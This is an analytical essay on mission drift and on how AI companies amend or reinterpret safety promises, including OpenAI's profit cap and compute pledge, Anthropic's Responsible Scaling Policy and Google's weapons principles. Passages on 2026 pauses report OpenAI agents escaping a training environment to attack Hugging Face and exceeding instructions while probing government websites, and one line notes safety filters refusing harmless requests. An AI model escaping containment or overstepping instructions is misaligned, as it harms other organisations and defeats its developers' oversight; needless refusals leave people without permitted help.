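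OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft needed a more precise definition of AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

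A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. A system that outperformed people at most jobs would meet the Charter's definition, but if OpenAI gave it away, it might never meet the financial one. A system that was extremely good at selling advertising could meet the financial definition without being able to do most people's work.

A financial test has an advantage in a contract, because estimating profits is easier than getting two companies with opposite interests to agree about intelligence. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and end Microsoft's rights, while Microsoft had a reason to deny that AGI had arrived. The contract also did not amend OpenAI's charitable mission or make earning $100 billion its purpose. The definition is still troubling, because a commercial partner helped decide when the technology at the center of a charity's mission would officially count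 as achieved.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft also received rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so less money depended on the declaration. A panel is harder for either company to control than a definition they negotiate privately. But the announcement did not include a definition for the panel to apply, so the meaning of AGI would depend partly on who sat on the panel.

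OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely. In April 2025, it told a federal court in its litigation with Elon Musk that AGI was artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This leaves out the Charter's references to autonomy and economically valuable work. Computers have outperformed people at arithmetic for decades, so the phrase doesn't define AGI without some such qualification.

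### Two readings of the missing word

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the missing word "safely" while reading the 2024 return. He argues that the changes signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of the safety of its products. He also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety, because neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it.

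When OpenAI set out its plan to restructure in December 2024, it said its "words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". It said this before signing the return that Ebrahim criticized, so the statement is not a reply to him and does not mention the word "safely". It refers to an earlier change of wording, which OpenAI (2019) had already adopted when it announced its for-profit arm. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) similarly described nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission" and promised that the new company would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

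OpenAI went further in the Musk case, telling the court that it had had "one mission" since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The statements of purpose in its founding certificate and first four tax returns do not mention AGI. The claim is true only if the mission was always to benefit humanity and everything else was a means. That is a plausible account of what the founders hoped for, but it has the weakness that Perrow identified. The aim is so broad that OpenAI could describe almost any change as a change of means.

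OpenAI has a good argument that the short mission rules out the largest dangers even without the word "safely", because AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. The argument is weaker for smaller harms. Ebrahim mentions lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of wrongful death and psychological manipulation. If a chatbot helped 100 million people and contributed to the deaths of a few users, its maker could plausibly claim that it benefits humanity, but would find it much harder to claim that it does so safely.

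OpenAI's documents still mention safety outside the mission statement. In its 2024 return, the description of the year's work refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". Ebrahim acknowledges that the restructuring came with safety conditions, including a committee that could halt a product's release. The company's directors must also consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

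The wording matters more because directors may consider only the mission when they decide about safety, and the mission no longer mentions safety. They have to work out what "benefits all of humanity" requires, and a director who wanted to release a product early could argue that delay would deprive people of its benefits. The old wording would have made that argument harder to defend, although OpenAI never defined "safely" either.

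Ebrahim's point about accountability is therefore stronger than his claim about priorities. The change of wording cannot show that OpenAI started making different decisions, and he does not identify a product that it released because the word was removed. He also equates ownership with control when he writes that the nonprofit's board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control because the foundation owns only 26 percent of the company. But the foundation's board appoints all the company's directors, as he notes, and the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) provides for the nonprofit to retain control.

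### Measuring the change

Researchers have tried to measure mission drift without relying on a reader's interpretation. Ma, Jing and Han (2018), in *Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift*, compared nonprofits' mission statements with their program descriptions using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how much vocabulary two texts share. Because an organization usually has several programs, they combined its scores as a sum, an average, and a weighted version of each. They found that donations from individuals and income from services were associated with closer alignment, while donations from organizations and membership dues were associated with weaker alignment.

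The method turns each text into a list of word counts and compares the lists. In the simplest version, which counts each distinct word once, the formula is

similarity = shared words ÷ √(words in the first text × words in the second text).

Two texts with exactly the same words score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. The formula can also compare two versions of a mission, although Ma and colleagues designed their measure to compare a mission with programs.

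Without minor words such as "that" and "all", and without "OpenAI", "mission" and "AI", the first sentence of the 2023 mission has 13 distinct words: build, general, purpose, artificial, intelligence, safely, benefits, humanity, unconstrained, need, generate, financial and return. The 2024 mission has six: ensure, artificial, general, intelligence, benefits and humanity. They share five, so the similarity is 5 ÷ √(13 × 6), or about 0.57.

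The score looks more or less reasonable until one tries smaller edits to the same 2023 sentence.

| Edit to the first sentence of the 2023 mission | Shared words | Words after the edit | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "safely" | 12 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Replace "safely" with "dangerously" | 12 | 13 | 0.92 |
| Delete the phrase about financial return | 8 | 8 | 0.78 |
| Use the 2024 mission instead | 5 | 6 | 0.57 |

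Deleting "safely", the most disputed deletion, barely affects the score. If OpenAI had kept the word in the 2024 mission, the similarity would have risen only from 0.57 to 0.63. A mission to build AI that "dangerously" benefits humanity would still score 0.92. Deleting the phrase about financial return has a larger effect, but only because the phrase contains five of the counted words.

A researcher could give extra weight to words like "safely", but would first have to decide which words matter, and the method was supposed to avoid that judgment. Comparing missions with programs raises another problem, because the same organization writes both texts. OpenAI ended its program descriptions for 2022, 2023 and 2024 with a sentence about developing safe general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity, and such a sentence raises the score whatever the programs do.

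Text similarity is more useful for finding documents that a person should read. A computer could compare every charity's mission with the previous year's and pick out the ones that changed. But it would need a very sensitive threshold to catch the loss of one important word, and that threshold would also flag thousands of trivial edits.

### Charities that removed diversity language

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, studied a much larger group of charities. It used a computer search and human readers to compare the missions in tax returns filed in 2025 with those from the year before. More than 1,000 charities had removed or toned down language about race, inequity or disadvantaged groups. Early in 2025, President Trump had ordered his administration to root out "illegal" diversity, equity and inclusion programs, and charities that ran them faced possible investigations and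 funding cuts.

Reporters started with a list of about 20 terms, such as "underrepresented" and "low-income", and used AI to find subtler edits. They then read each charity's two most recent missions and excluded charities that had dropped a term but kept a clear commitment to diversity. About three-quarters of the remaining charities had removed at least one listed term. The rest had made changes that a keyword search would have missed.

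About half of the charities that changed their wording reported no government funding. They may still have had reason to please the government, because it can investigate charities as well as fund them. A lawyer whose group opposes the policy described a "chilling effect through fear, intimidation and confusion". On this account, charities acted before anyone had threatened them individually.

As with the famous case studies, the figure cannot show how much government funding mattered without a comparison, in this case how many of the charities that kept their wording received government money.

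Nearly all the charities that ProPublica contacted declined to discuss their edits in depth. Some that responded gave explanations similar to OpenAI's. The head of the Galt Foundation, which helps people with disabilities find work, called the edit a business decision and said the group's actual mission had not changed. The National Association of Community Health Centers distinguished between the mission on its tax form and its real one. Three organizations said they had removed the language before Trump's second election, as part of routine planning.

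These explanations may well be true. A charity can serve the same people after deleting the word "disadvantaged", and a lawyer who advises nonprofits suggested removing such terms from public documents while reassuring supporters privately. OpenAI's explanation is also more believable because organizations do change their tax forms for reasons unrelated to their work. But the charities had an identifiable threat to avoid, whereas neither Ebrahim nor Gioino names anyone who asked OpenAI to stop mentioning safety.

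Changing its language did not always protect a charity, either. The Center for Workforce Inclusion, which helps older people find jobs, removed a commitment to disadvantaged adults from its website and renamed itself CWI Works. The White House still called the center "leftist" and "DEI-promoting" when proposing deep cuts to the program that funded much of its work. BrightSpark Early Learning Services, a childcare charity near Seattle that received more than a quarter of its revenue from federal grants, kept the word "anti-racist" in its mission.

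## Specific promises that became expensive to keep

AI companies have also made promises narrower than their missions, some with a number or a named condition. These are easier to check than an aim such as benefiting humanity, and several have become costly. A company can then keep its promise, openly amend it, stop acting on it, or reinterpret it so that the same words require less.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

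In 2019, OpenAI capped investors' returns at up to 100 times what they put in and promised that its nonprofit would own everything above that. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes an Observer writer who thought the cap was so high that it "might as well not exist".

The cap began to matter as investors came to believe that OpenAI might earn that much. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI would drop the cap, and it did so when it restructured that October. He said that capped profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

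This explanation is weaker than the one OpenAI gave in December 2024, that investors would not put in enough money if their profits were capped. If competition stops any one company from earning enormous profits, the cap will rarely apply, and investors have little reason to want it removed. Removing it benefits them only if OpenAI might earn more than the cap allows, and in that case they receive money that would have gone to the nonprofit.

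The nonprofit did get something in exchange. Under the cap it was last in line, because investors could collect up to their limits first. After the restructuring it owned 26 percent of the company. In a simplified calculation, which ignores later share sales and the nonprofit's right to more shares if the price rises steeply, the cap would have been better for the nonprofit only if

total profits − total of all the caps > 0.26 × total profits.

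The nonprofit receives less under the new arrangement than it would have under the cap if total profits exceed about 1.35 times the total of the caps. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the cap and would receive $312 billion now. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap and would receive $1.3 trillion now. The cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI does extremely well, and in that case the new arrangement is worse for the nonprofit.

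OpenAI amended this promise openly, although the public learned of the 20 percent increases from the press.

### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that companies close to AGI would race each other and neglect safety. It committed "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, it said, would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The clause was still in the Charter when *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quoted it.

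If OpenAI kept this promise, its investors could lose most of what they paid for, since they bought shares in a company that was trying to win. OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the condition, and it is the only judge of whether one has. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, because it was founded to make AI safe and its chief executive now writes about its commercial lead. But OpenAI could say that Anthropic is not close enough to AGI or does not share OpenAI's values, and outsiders could not easily disprove either claim.

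Antitrust law might also be an obstacle. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output or divide up a market, and Felstead examines whether this could deter AI companies from cooperating on safety. A company can usually decide on its own to stop making a product without breaking that law. An agreement with the rival it is helping would be riskier, and OpenAI had planned to settle the details through such agreements. Felstead suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation by adapting existing laws on joint research, or that regulators could publish guidance on what they will allow.

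Companies have cooperated in smaller ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models while continuing to compete. OpenAI has neither kept nor broken its promise to stop competing, because it has never had to decide whether the promise's condition was met. If it ever decides that a rival narrowly fails to meet that condition, it will not have to disclose the decision.

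### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, and gave it four years. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work. Computing power is an AI company's scarcest resource, and the chips the team used could not also train or run products.

The pledge was less precise than it looked. It referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 percent. OpenAI also didn't publish how much computing power it had, when the team would receive its share, or which other projects might count towards that share.

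Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating the work across its research. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI did not withdraw the pledge, so the pledge is best described as lapsed. The four years do not end until July 2027, though, and OpenAI could in principle show that it had used the promised computing power for similar work elsewhere.

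Later closures of safety teams make that harder to believe. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring agreement, OpenAI dissolved four such teams in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The last closed shortly before a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment in July 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The review's summary dates all four closures after the restructuring, but OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness before it, in 2024.

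When a company closes a team, the members may continue their research elsewhere in the company, but they lose the manager whose job was to ask for computing power and complain when it didn't come. Because the research had its own team, Leike could say that the team was short of computing power.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The longer the safeguards took, the more time rivals would have to overtake Anthropic.

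Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records what each version altered.

| Version | Relevant change | Commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far from dangerous; allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three | Kept |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Kept |
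| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required the third level's security to stop sophisticated insiders | Kept |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry | Replaced with conditional delays |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too | Conditional |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled out treating AI research as automated merely because AI offsets a slowdown from other causes | Conditional |

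The versions before 3.0 kept the pause but changed what would trigger it. Anthropic had to pause only if its safeguards fell below its own standard, so a lower standard made a pause less likely. It published version 2.2 eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the third level. It reasonably explained that the main danger at that level was that many people would misuse the model, and that very few employees could steal it. But a company that has to meet a standard within days is in a poor position to judge whether the standard is too strict.

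Anthropic did keep that part of the promise by applying the third level's safeguards, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards took some computing power, and the filters refused some harmless requests.

Version 3.0 changed the pause itself. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. The new policy lists what the whole industry should do and, separately, what Anthropic will do regardless. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused and the others did not, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective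 regulation.

Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because it expected that keeping it would mean losing its position, before it had to make that choice.

Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will delay until its safeguards match theirs. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

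Neither case covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A pause would be most expensive in that situation, which is the one Anthropic describes in its own argument. The policy adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but nobody could show that it had failed to consider a pause.

The policy does require Anthropic to defend the argument that a careless rival would do worse if Anthropic held back. If the industry's models pose a high risk and Anthropic uses that argument to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors' models and safeguards, and explain what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and the trustees who look after its mission must then explicitly approve the decision. Most companies that invoke competition offer less than this, although Anthropic still writes the comparison itself.

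Some people deny that the old policy was a promise to pause unilaterally. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor conceded that it had been easy to get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible. Another replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had urged them to hold the company to it. The word "implicitly" in the 2023 text gives some support to those who deny there was such a promise. But employees who used the policy to reassure critics presumably wanted those critics to believe it was binding.

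Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some stopped giving any weight to AI companies' voluntary promises. Still, Anthropic amended this promise more openly than OpenAI or Google amended theirs in most of the other cases here. It published both versions, admitted that the new one required less of it, and gave its reasons.

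### Promises not to work for the military

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract expire and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

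That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The second reason makes it unclear how much money Google gave up for its principles, but the company kept its promise for more than six years.

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The new text refers to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which is a much weaker limit because international law permits most weapons. Google amended the promise in public, but the post announcing the new principles did not draw attention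 to the deleted list, so a reader could easily have missed the change. Journalists soon noticed it.

OpenAI was less open about a similar change. Until January 2024, it banned using its models for "military and warfare" purposes. It then deleted those words from its usage policy. Feldman and colleagues describe the change as quiet, and the news site The Intercept reported it. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were clearer and easier to apply, and it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. But the old rule was already clear, and the most noticeable effect of the edit was to allow business that the rule had forbidden. In June 2025, the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

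### Pauses and delays in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work in 2026 when it cost them something.

OpenAI halted development of its models in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the decision to OpenAI. It later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

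Both pauses followed public incidents, when OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to pause. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and by September California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face attack. It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's restraint was voluntary.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks without such an incident to respond to. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.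 Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one.

The delay may have hurt Anthropic more than it slowed AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can continue their research during the six weeks, so the next model starts later but with better methods.

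The 14-day wait could matter more, although it attracted less attention. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures all come from one group's model and are very uncertain.

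Outsiders also cannot check how much the delay disrupted Anthropic's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick now that Amodei had made the claim publicly. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities work to safety, which is harder to explain as normal scheduling.

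No promise required Anthropic to delay training. It had given up its commitment to pause alone nine months earlier, yet it delayed training alone, 11 days after listing its shares. The company had enough cash to wait. Its leaders may also have been more willing to show restraint when they could choose how long it lasted. A pause that had to continue until safeguards were ready could have lasted much longer than six weeks.

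Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. Anthropic has begun to keep the promise Amodei made in September to admit outside evaluators, who had started work by November with access similar to an employee's.

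### What OpenAI's proposed limits require

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human empowerment as both "the reason to keep building AI" and the reason for limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

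OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed this a week earlier, and OpenAI published its own scores. This is useful because a limit needs a measure that companies can compare.

But the proposal does not bind OpenAI to anything yet. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. That is a strong preference, but with no defined limit and no one to judge compliance, OpenAI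 could build almost any system and claim that people were still in control.

Unlike the Charter, the proposal also depends on other companies acting. In 2018 OpenAI made a unilateral promise to stop competing if a suitable rival got close to building AGI. In 2026 it argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not be left behind. Anthropic made the same change when it replaced its promise to pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Until everyone accepts shared limits, each company can sincerely support them and still continue as before.

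### How companies score on their commitments

The commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, most of them in 2023, are a fairer sample than these well-known promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its behavior.

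The average score was 54 percent (52 percent in another version of the study). OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a trained model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

OpenAI's first place is surprising given what happened to its computing pledge and safety teams, but the scores probably measure different behavior. Many of the White House commitments concerned testing models, reporting their capabilities and sharing information, and a large company can do much of this without giving up a product or an investor. It can therefore score well and still abandon a promise that would cost it billions.

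Because Wang and colleagues relied on public information, a company could also score low because it didn't disclose what it had done. This matters most for model weight security, since describing defenses in detail would help attackers. The low average is consistent with companies neglecting expensive commitments, but secrecy could explain much of it.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also found shortcomings. Several people told the news site that the commitments were still a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law, and officials could see how a policy worked before requiring it. These benefits can justify a voluntary promise even if some companies break it, provided somebody checks whether companies keep it and a law eventually follows.

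### Are precise promises changed more openly?

The cases support only part of the plausible hypothesis that companies amend precise promises in public, because everyone can see that the old wording no longer fits, and reinterpret vague ones without telling anyone.

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Outcome | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Largely, because it had a number and was in contracts | Openly amended | OpenAI announced it |
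| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | No, because OpenAI judges the condition | Never applied | There was nothing to announce |
| OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power | No, because it published no accounts | Lapsed | Former staff and the press |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Partly | Openly amended | Anthropic published a new version |
| Google's exclusion of weapons | Partly | Amended, with little notice of the deletion | Journalists compared the texts |
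| OpenAI's ban on military use | Partly | Amended without an announcement | The press |

Companies had to edit the clearer promises. Google could hardly have built weapons while its principles ruled them out, so it changed the principles. Anyone with the old text can compare it with the new one and see the edit. But a company may not mention the change, and OpenAI didn't mention removing its ban on military use, which was one of the clearest rules in the table.

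The computing pledge shows that a number alone does not make a promise precise enough. OpenAI specified twenty percent but published no total or schedule, so it could let the pledge lapse as quietly as if it had promised "substantial resources".

Organizations seem to be more open about changing a promise when someone outside management is entitled to know. OpenAI could not remove its profit cap without negotiating with investors and satisfying two state attorneys general. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. Google and OpenAI had no comparable duty to list what they deleted from their principles and usage policies.

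Six well-known promises cannot settle the question, and the sample is biased against vague promises that companies reinterpreted. If OpenAI's managers had once decided that a rival didn't meet the Charter's condition, the Charter would read exactly as it does now. A better test would list every promise the companies made in a given year, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments, and ask current and former employees each year what they understood each promise to require.

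## Wording that makes reinterpretation harder

Careful wording can make it harder for a board to reinterpret its mission without changing the text. A determined board can still amend the mission or break it, but it has to do so where donors, staff and officials can see.

A vague mission is easy to change without anyone noticing. Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, argue that intangible goals are prone to displacement because nobody can show that the organization has failed. A literacy charity that exists to "open minds" could spend most of its budget on a new headquarters without contradicting its mission. Its managers could still measure income and staff numbers, and would tend to pursue those instead.

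Some of this vagueness comes from the work itself. Hall (2006), in *Evaluating Foundations (To Whom, for What, and Who Says?)*, quotes two management scholars who called nonprofits' services "notoriously intangible and difficult to measure". But some people prefer vagueness. DKT International's *Charities Need a Bottom Line Too* (2025) lists fear of accountability first among six reasons for unclear goals, and Nagy and Walsh, in *Managerial Blurring of Employee Goals*, found that company managers sometimes blur their employees' goals on purpose. This complicates Warner and Havens's argument, because if leaders who want room to change course also write vague missions, vague missions will often precede displacement even if the wording has no effect of its own.

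### What each feature blocks

Eight features of a text can each rule out a particular kind of convenient reading.

A mission that names an observable outcome stops an organization from counting effort as success. A charity that exists to "improve access to clean water" can cite the wells it has dug as proof of success. If its mission is for every household in a district to have a working tap by a certain year, it has failed if any household lacks one by then, however many wells it dug. The charity can still choose a district where success was likely anyway.

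Defining a word makes it harder to apply it to something new. The U.S. Constitution lets Congress regulate "commerce" among the states but does not define the word. *Book Review* (2009), a blog post about research on constitutions, points out that the Supreme Court has read "commerce" to cover civil rights and pollution. A definition would have made that reading harder, though people could have argued about the definition's words too.

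Many of the older organizations kept their activity but changed whom they served. Naming the beneficiaries in the mission makes that change harder. A workshop "for blind people who cannot find other work" could not have kept its most employable workers and still claimed to follow its purpose. Naming beneficiaries also gives those people a reason to defend the text. Ginsburg and Melton (2014) suggest in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* that detailed constitutions last longer partly because some of their details promise benefits to powerful groups. However, a mission's beneficiaries are seldom powerful, and humanity as a whole has no representative to complain on its behalf.

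When a mission lists several aims without ranking them, managers decide which one gives way when they conflict, and can decide differently each year. Ranking the aims removes that choice. But a strict ranking can be unworkable, because "safety before revenue" would forbid any sale that carried the slightest risk. A ranking is more likely to last if it sets a minimum level of safety that the organization must meet however much revenue is at stake. Managers may still deny that the aims conflict in a particular case.

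A trigger names a condition and the action that must follow, so leaders cannot accept an obligation in principle and postpone it forever. Presidential term limits work this way, and *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a 2007 working paper, describes what happened to several of them. Mexico's one-term limit held. Brazil's constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and replaced it. The limit did not stop him, but everyone could see what he had done. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina got their limits amended instead.

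Stating a rule's purpose excludes readings that follow its words but defeat that purpose. For example, a laboratory could satisfy a requirement to "test every model before release" with a worthless test, but not if the text adds that the tests are meant to find dangers before the public encounters them.

People will still disagree about how to apply this wording, and if the text names no one to settle disputes, management will settle them. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival names no one. A named outside interpreter stops a company from judging its own case, provided the company cannot replace the interpreter with a friendlier one. In 2021 El Salvador's ruling party replaced the judges who interpret the country's constitution. Within months the new judges ruled that the president could stand for a second consecutive term, although lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid it.

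Without a demanding rule for amendment, a board could quickly delete the other seven features. Under Norway's 1814 constitution, an amendment proposed in one parliament must be passed by two-thirds of another parliament after an election. A company could similarly require a second vote a year later, which would prevent a hurried change during a funding round. But people who cannot amend a text may reinterpret it instead. The 2007 working paper treats amendment and reinterpretation as partial substitutes, although *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), a review essay, considers it far from clear that rigid constitutions undergo more informal change.

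### Evidence from national constitutions

Few researchers have tested whether wording protects a mission. *Do Mission Statements Matter for Nonprofit Performance?* (Pandey, Kim and Pandey, 2017) analyzed the language of performing arts organizations' mission statements and found that one attribute, which it calls "activity", was associated with better performance, but it did not study whether the missions lasted. The best large body of evidence is about constitutions.

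Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied 935 national constitutions written between 1789 and 2005. They recorded what each one contained and when it began and ended, then estimated how wars, coups and features of the text affected the risk that a country would replace it in a given year. Only half of the constitutions lasted more than 19 years.

Constitutions lasted longer when the public had been involved in writing or approving them, when they were easier to amend or reinterpret, and when they were more specific, covering more topics in more detail. Those with the least public involvement had a life expectancy of 14 years, compared with 69 years for those with the most.

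In the 2007 working paper, the same three scholars used each constitution's amendment rules, such as the majority required and the number of bodies that had to agree, to estimate how likely an amendment was in any year. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend than average.

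The evidence about detail is weaker. In the working paper, the three scholars expected longer constitutions to be less durable, because specific commitments constrain leaders, but found that they were slightly more durable. By the time the book appeared, their theory predicted that detail would help. An explanation that researchers adopt after seeing a result needs a test on new data, and constitutions written since 2005 are still too young to provide one. According to *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin have also criticized how the study measured specificity. Ginsburg and Melton point out that negotiators who agree on many details probably trust one another, and that trust, rather than the detail itself, could be what makes the constitution last.

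The finding about amendment has become less useful to drafters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton reported that a country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. The 2016 review essay objects that counting amendments is a poor way to measure a culture, but it agrees that the same rule can work differently in different countries. Greece, for example, gives the people a larger role by holding a general election between the two stages of an amendment, but Greeks vote on other issues, so the election mostly adds delay.

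The U.S. Constitution is the oldest national constitution still in force, but it does not fit the pattern because it is not especially inclusive, flexible or specific. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 even though she smoked until she was 117 and started again a year later.

Even if all these findings were solid, they would be an imperfect guide to missions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2006), an earlier draft of the working paper, counts a constitution as alive until someone formally suspends or replaces it, whether or not it still has any practical effect. By that standard, OpenAI's claim to be unconstrained by a need for financial return was alive until OpenAI deleted it in 2025, even if it had stopped affecting decisions before then.

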